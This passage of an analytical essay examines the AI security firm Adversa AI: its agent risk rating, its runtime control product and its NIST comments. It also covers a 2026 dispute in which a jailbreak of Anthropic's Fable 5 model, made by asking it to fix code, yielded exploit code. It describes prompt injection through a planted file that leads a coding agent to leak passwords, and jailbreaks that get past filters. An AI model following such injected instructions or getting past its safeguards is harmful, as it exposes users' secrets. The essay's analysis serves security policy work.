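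The raters worked from public documents and research and didn't attack the agents, so SecurityWeek's headline, *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*, is misleading. Adversa AI went further in its launch announcement, writing that 98 percent of the agents "ship critically vulnerable". An agent with the trifecta has a dangerous set of abilities, but that doesn't show that an attack on it would succeed.

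Adversa AI has published the full scoring method, which makes the rating much easier to judge than most of its figures. An agent gets an attack surface A from 1 to 10, a blast radius B (the damage it could do) from 1 to 10, and a defence score D from 0 to 15. Its overall score, where higher is better, is

B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B. Suppose two equally exposed agents both have a defence score of 7. One could do great damage and has a B of 8, so it scores 8, which the published scale labels "minimal risk". The other could do very little damage and has a B of 2, so it scores 2, or "critical risk". The formula is meant to reward useful power that comes with good defences, but a buyer who took the score as a measure of danger would choose the more dangerous agent.

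One of the report's main findings is that an agent's ability to run tools explains 76 percent of the variation in blast radius. This result is partly built into the method, because running code is one of the things that blast radius measures. The finding that 83 percent of claimed defences lack public evidence is more useful, because buyers can ask suppliers for that evidence.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributed the rating to "independent researchers" and didn't mention Adversa. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* calls the rating "vendor-neutral" and credits outside contributors and reviewers. But Polyakov is a co-author, and Adversa hosts the report. Coding agents, which write and run software, were one of the two worst-rated classes, and by September Adversa was selling protection for them. The method also marks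 an agent down when someone publishes an attack on it, and Adversa had published attacks on several coding agents.

### From testing to runtime control

In early 2026 the footer of Adversa AI's site still advertised "continuous red teaming of AI systems, trustworthy AI research & advisory". In January the company called itself the leading platform for continuous red teaming of AI. By late November its home page, *Ship AI without shipping risk*, led with security for coding agents and offered red teaming "on request".

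The new product is a *runtime control*, software that watches an agent's actions as they happen and blocks dangerous ones. For example, a coding agent might read a file in which an attacker has hidden instructions, open a password store and then publish the passwords along with some code. Each step could be normal work on its own. The software links the steps, adds up their risk and stops the agent when the total passes a limit set by the customer. Adversa AI's *Stop the damage, not the developers* describes the product as in early access, with its first customers using it.

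This change follows naturally from Polyakov's view. If nobody can make a model impossible to fool, it makes sense to limit what a fooled model can do, as banks limit what a fooled clerk can do. Runtime control arguably fits the view better than testing, because a test only finds weaknesses. But the same view had supported the testing business for years, and the popularity of coding agents is reason enough to sell protection for them. Much of the product's value also doesn't depend on attackers. Adversa AI acknowledges in *AI detection and response for agents* that attacks are less frequent than ordinary mistakes and agents misbehaving on their own.

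The shift fits poorly with the company's earlier marketing. In August Adversa AI called continuous red teaming and repair "the only viable way to protect agentic systems", and described one-off assessments as "valuable, not viable long-term". In November its *About Us* offered red teaming as "a scoped engagement", which sounds much like a one-off assessment.

Adversa also claims that the policies its customers write today will "still hold against attacks invented next year". This is partly true, because a rule that cuts an agent off from the internet after it has read an outside web page works however cleverly the attacker words the page. But an attacker may find a route that the rule doesn't cover, and *Self-Evolving Defense* cites research in which adaptive attackers beat runtime defences too. The software also lets agents keep working if it crashes, which suits developers but leaves the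 agents unguarded.

Polyakov made a bolder promise in the interview that Adversa AI summarised in October 2023, six months after the company's post on universal jailbreaks. He described the company as "guardians of the AI realm, ensuring not a single breach". He also tells reporters that every model can be broken. That doesn't strictly contradict the promise, since good controls can prevent a breach even when someone has broken the model. But no security company can guarantee that there will never be a breach, and given what he tells reporters, Polyakov should have known better than to suggest it.

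### Checking the company's figures

Polyakov earns money when businesses worry about attacks on AI. That is a good reason to check his claims about those attacks, but it doesn't make him wrong. The case for regular testing also appears in sources with no stake in Adversa, and the company's own comparison gives some readers reasons not to buy its platform.

Some of Adversa AI's figures are easier to check than others. The company provides the weights and formula for its agent rating, and it gives the number of attempts testers made for its ranking of 100 model configurations. It also reports that its runtime software takes a median of 0.2 milliseconds to decide whether to block an action, which it measured on a customer's system in October 2026. Outsiders can't verify that figure, but the company offers to repeat the measurement in every trial, so buyers can check it themselves.

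Adversa AI's claim that its team can break any frontier model in under four hours has no such support. The company doesn't name the models, describe the attacks or explain what counts as a break. Getting one forbidden answer might take minutes, while British government testers took seven hours to find a universal jailbreak on some models. Four hours could be remarkable or ordinary, depending on which of these Adversa means.

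## Security testing in regulation and standards

Polyakov wants AI standards to include security testing, but he doesn't appear to have publicly called for a law requiring companies to do it. His main request to government was in a comment he co-signed in 2021 on voluntary guidance for companies.

### Two comments to NIST

In 2021 NIST began work on its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the harm that AI systems can do, and invited public comments. Polyakov and Neelou sent theirs in September, as *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-16176* (2021). In the attachment, *Adversa's Comments for the NIST AI RMF*, they wrote that companies often mismanage AI risks because they don't know about them. They asked NIST to list awareness of the risks as a prerequisite for managing them, and to present risk management as "a regular process", with staff training, incident plans and suitable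 tools. They didn't ask for mandatory testing. The closest they came was to attach the security lifecycle from their April study, in which red teaming is one step among many.

They also asked for clearer terms, complaining that the existing ones were confusing. They proposed sorting the qualities of a trustworthy system into those that matter in normal conditions, those that matter under attack and those that concern social norms. They put robustness in the first group, although their conference slides had used the word for resistance to attack four months earlier.

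NIST published the framework in January 2023. It didn't adopt their three groups, but NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes staff training and recommends "continuous" risk management. Crediting Adversa with this would go too far. NIST also held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

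Adversa's comment on the second of those drafts was more specific about security, but Polyakov's name isn't on it. In *Adversa AI expert feedback for the NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft*, Neelou asked for changes to three of the framework's four parts: *map*, where a company works out what could go wrong; *measure*, where it tests; and *manage*, where it deals with what it has found.

He wanted a separate entry for threat modelling in *map*, because the draft covered intended uses and accidental harm but barely mentioned people who set out to break a system. The request was sensible, because a shop that lists only the expected users of its AI assistant may overlook the customer who wants an undeserved refund. The final text has no separate entry for threat modelling.

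In *measure*, Neelou wanted NIST to expand entry 2.7, on security. He thought testing should start from a threat model, use a variety of metrics and follow a recognised method. In NIST's *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022), the entry was a single sentence that called for companies to evaluate security "regularly" and document the results. The final entry is still one sentence, but NIST removed "regularly". It made the same cut in the entries on bias and privacy but not in the one on safety, and it still recommends regular testing as general advice elsewhere in the framework. NIST also tied the security evaluation to risks that the company identified in the *map* stage. This is a small step towards what Neelou wanted, though NIST added the same phrase to several other entries.

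For *manage*, Neelou asked NIST to give security its own lifecycle, based on its older Cybersecurity Framework for protecting computer systems. NIST didn't do this, but the final text lists the Cybersecurity Framework as relevant to AI security, which the same section of the draft did not. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the older framework to AI. This is close to what Neelou proposed three years earlier, though there is no sign that his comment prompted it.

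Neelou also recommended the "Adversa Top 10 AI Vulnerabilities" as a baseline for the tests. He described the list as unbiased and wrote that Adversa had based it on 5,000 academic papers. He also cited MITRE's ATLAS, an independent catalogue of attacks. But if NIST had agreed, a government guide would have sent readers to the website of Adversa, a company that sells security tests.

The list also soon became outdated. It includes evasion, poisoning and several ways to extract data, but neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection. The nearest item is "reprogramming", which means getting a system to carry out tasks it wasn't meant for. Comments were due by 29 September 2022, and ChatGPT came out two months later. If NIST had written the list into its framework, the list would already have lacked the best-known attacks on chatbots when the framework was published, while NIST's one vague sentence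 still covers them.

NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST, the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which affects security testing.

### His posts in standards groups

Polyakov discussed regulation again in an October 2023 interview with the website SafetyDetectives. According to Adversa AI's summary, he acknowledged the importance of the privacy laws GDPR, in Europe, and CCPA, in California, and mentioned the company's contributions to the NIST framework. He also argued for broader awareness in the industry, as he and Neelou had in 2021. The summary does not include a call for compulsory testing.

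Adversa AI's site lists several posts he has taken on since then. He co-leads work on the security of AI agents at the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. He is on the core team of AIVSS, an OWASP project to score the severity of AI vulnerabilities. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its list of common security flaws in web applications. He is also vice chair for cybersecurity of an AI chapter of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers.

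None of these groups can compel anyone to test, but voluntary guidance gains force when a large customer writes it into a contract or an auditor uses it as a checklist. Adversa benefits when that happens, because it sells red teaming with "audit packs mapped to the frameworks your auditors use". This conflict of interest is common in security standards, since many of the people who know how to attack these systems work for companies that sell protection. Such groups therefore have good reason to publish their drafts and include members who don't sell security products or services.

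### How Adversa sells compliance

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety* reported that the order called on NIST to develop rules for red teaming and on certain developers to give the government their results before releasing a new model. Two days after the signing, Adversa AI responded with *White House Executive Order On Safe And Secure AI*, a post with no named author. It advised companies that wanted to "remain compliant" to have outside experts attack their systems, and recommended Adversa as "the foremost authority in the field".

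The post correctly noted that the reporting duty applied to developers of powerful AI systems. Very few companies were building models that large, so most of Adversa's potential customers had no such duty. The order also didn't require outside testers. Red teaming may still have been worth the money for these customers, but not because of the order.

Critics were already worried that Biden was relying too heavily on red teaming. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Axios that red teaming had pushed aside other ways of holding companies to account, such as assessing how an algorithm affects people. His colleague Ranjit Singh pointed out that nobody had settled what the models should be allowed to reveal, which a red team needs to know to tell a failure from a correct answer.

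Adversa AI also sells help with the EU's AI Act. In August 2026, two years after the EU adopted the Act, the company's *EU AI Act* page still listed fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover, figures from the 2021 draft. The adopted law sets a maximum of €35 million or 7 percent for practices it bans outright, and €15 million or 3 percent for breaking most other rules, including those on security.

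### What the law requires

Two duties in the AI Act are relevant to Polyakov's argument. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, this includes protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys.

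Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must carry out and document adversarial testing, or red teaming, and reduce the serious risks it finds. Neither article requires a model to be impossible to break. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers for neglecting them since August 2026.

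The United States has no equivalent federal duty. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order, which TechRadar describes in *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House*. It directs government departments to seek voluntary agreements with developers to test new models' hacking abilities for about a month before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order, and some of them had already been letting the government test their models for years.

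### The dispute over Fable 5

Ten days later the government took a much less voluntary approach to a model already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations, and sold Fable to the public with filters meant to block dangerous requests.

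On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

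The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, so outsiders know its reasons mainly from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued that evening, Anthropic wrote that officials had heard of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

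Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The exploit code is the more worrying result, and the first statement hadn't mentioned it. But Anthropic also reported that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, which would mean the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

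Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received Amazon's paper from Anthropic, denied that the findings described a jailbreak. *‘It's not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her calling the results "capabilities defenders need". The technique was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because Anthropic conceded that it had got past Fable's filters. But it had reached only requests that are probably harmless, which the company blocks as a precaution. Moussouris's real objection was that the result wasn't dangerous, and a rule against all jailbreaks doesn't account for that.

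Politics may have played a part. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser whom Kahn quoted, couldn't tell whether the ban was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Willison (2026), in *They screwed us*, pointed to an Axios report that blamed personality clashes, though he called it "gossip" and noted that it relied on unnamed sources. Others thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how the government would treat another company, but it shows what can happen when officials act on a jailbreak without an agreed way to judge how serious it is.

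The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop described as weeks of negotiation. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### Rules for a flaw that nobody can remove

Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to every company, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the conclusion follows from Polyakov's own claim that every model can be broken, since no model could then meet a rule against being jailbroken. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, had warned in 2023 that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive because some failures will always happen. It did advise companies to withdraw a system that is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk,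 but one narrow jailbreak doesn't show either.

A ban on jailbreaks would also reward developers for testing less. If each attack on a model independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that no attack succeeds is about 90 percent in a test of 100 attempts (0.999^100) and about 5 percent in a test of 3,000. A developer that tested the model thoroughly would therefore be much more likely to fail than one that tested it briefly. In Ma's article, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, raised a related worry that AI companies may now be less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government.

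A regulator could instead set a minimum level of resistance, such as requiring that a universal jailbreak cost at least $1,000 to find. On FAR.AI's July figures, Fable 5 would have passed easily and Grok 4.5 would have failed. This would be fairer than a ban, but the result would depend on who did the attacking, and the regulator would have to repeat the test as new techniques appeared. The need to repeat it is the strongest case for putting Polyakov's continuous testing into law. The minimum should also depend on what the model can do, since jailbreaking a poetry generator is a smaller problem than jailbreaking Mythos.

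Under a duty to test and repair, a developer would be at fault if it hadn't looked for vulnerabilities or had left a serious one unfixed, but not merely because someone found a jailbreak. Article 55 of the AI Act comes close to this. Deciding which vulnerabilities are serious is difficult, and Anthropic is drafting a scale for that with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two but might score higher on the others, since it seems to have needed little more than a request to fix some code.

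Anthropic proposed this scale just after a ban of nearly three weeks on its best product, and all four companies behind the scale sell AI, so it needs the same outside scrutiny as Adversa's top ten. OWASP's scoring project, which Polyakov works on, could provide some of that scrutiny. An agreed score would probably have been more useful to officials in June than another warning that models can be broken.

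Regulators could also limit the damage a broken model can do, for example by requiring a second approval before an AI agent makes a large payment. This works less well when the danger is the model's answer, because nobody can take back exploit code once a criminal has it. For those models, developers have to rely more on resistance, quick repairs and control over who gets access. Anthropic already limits access to Mythos, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks and shut them down.
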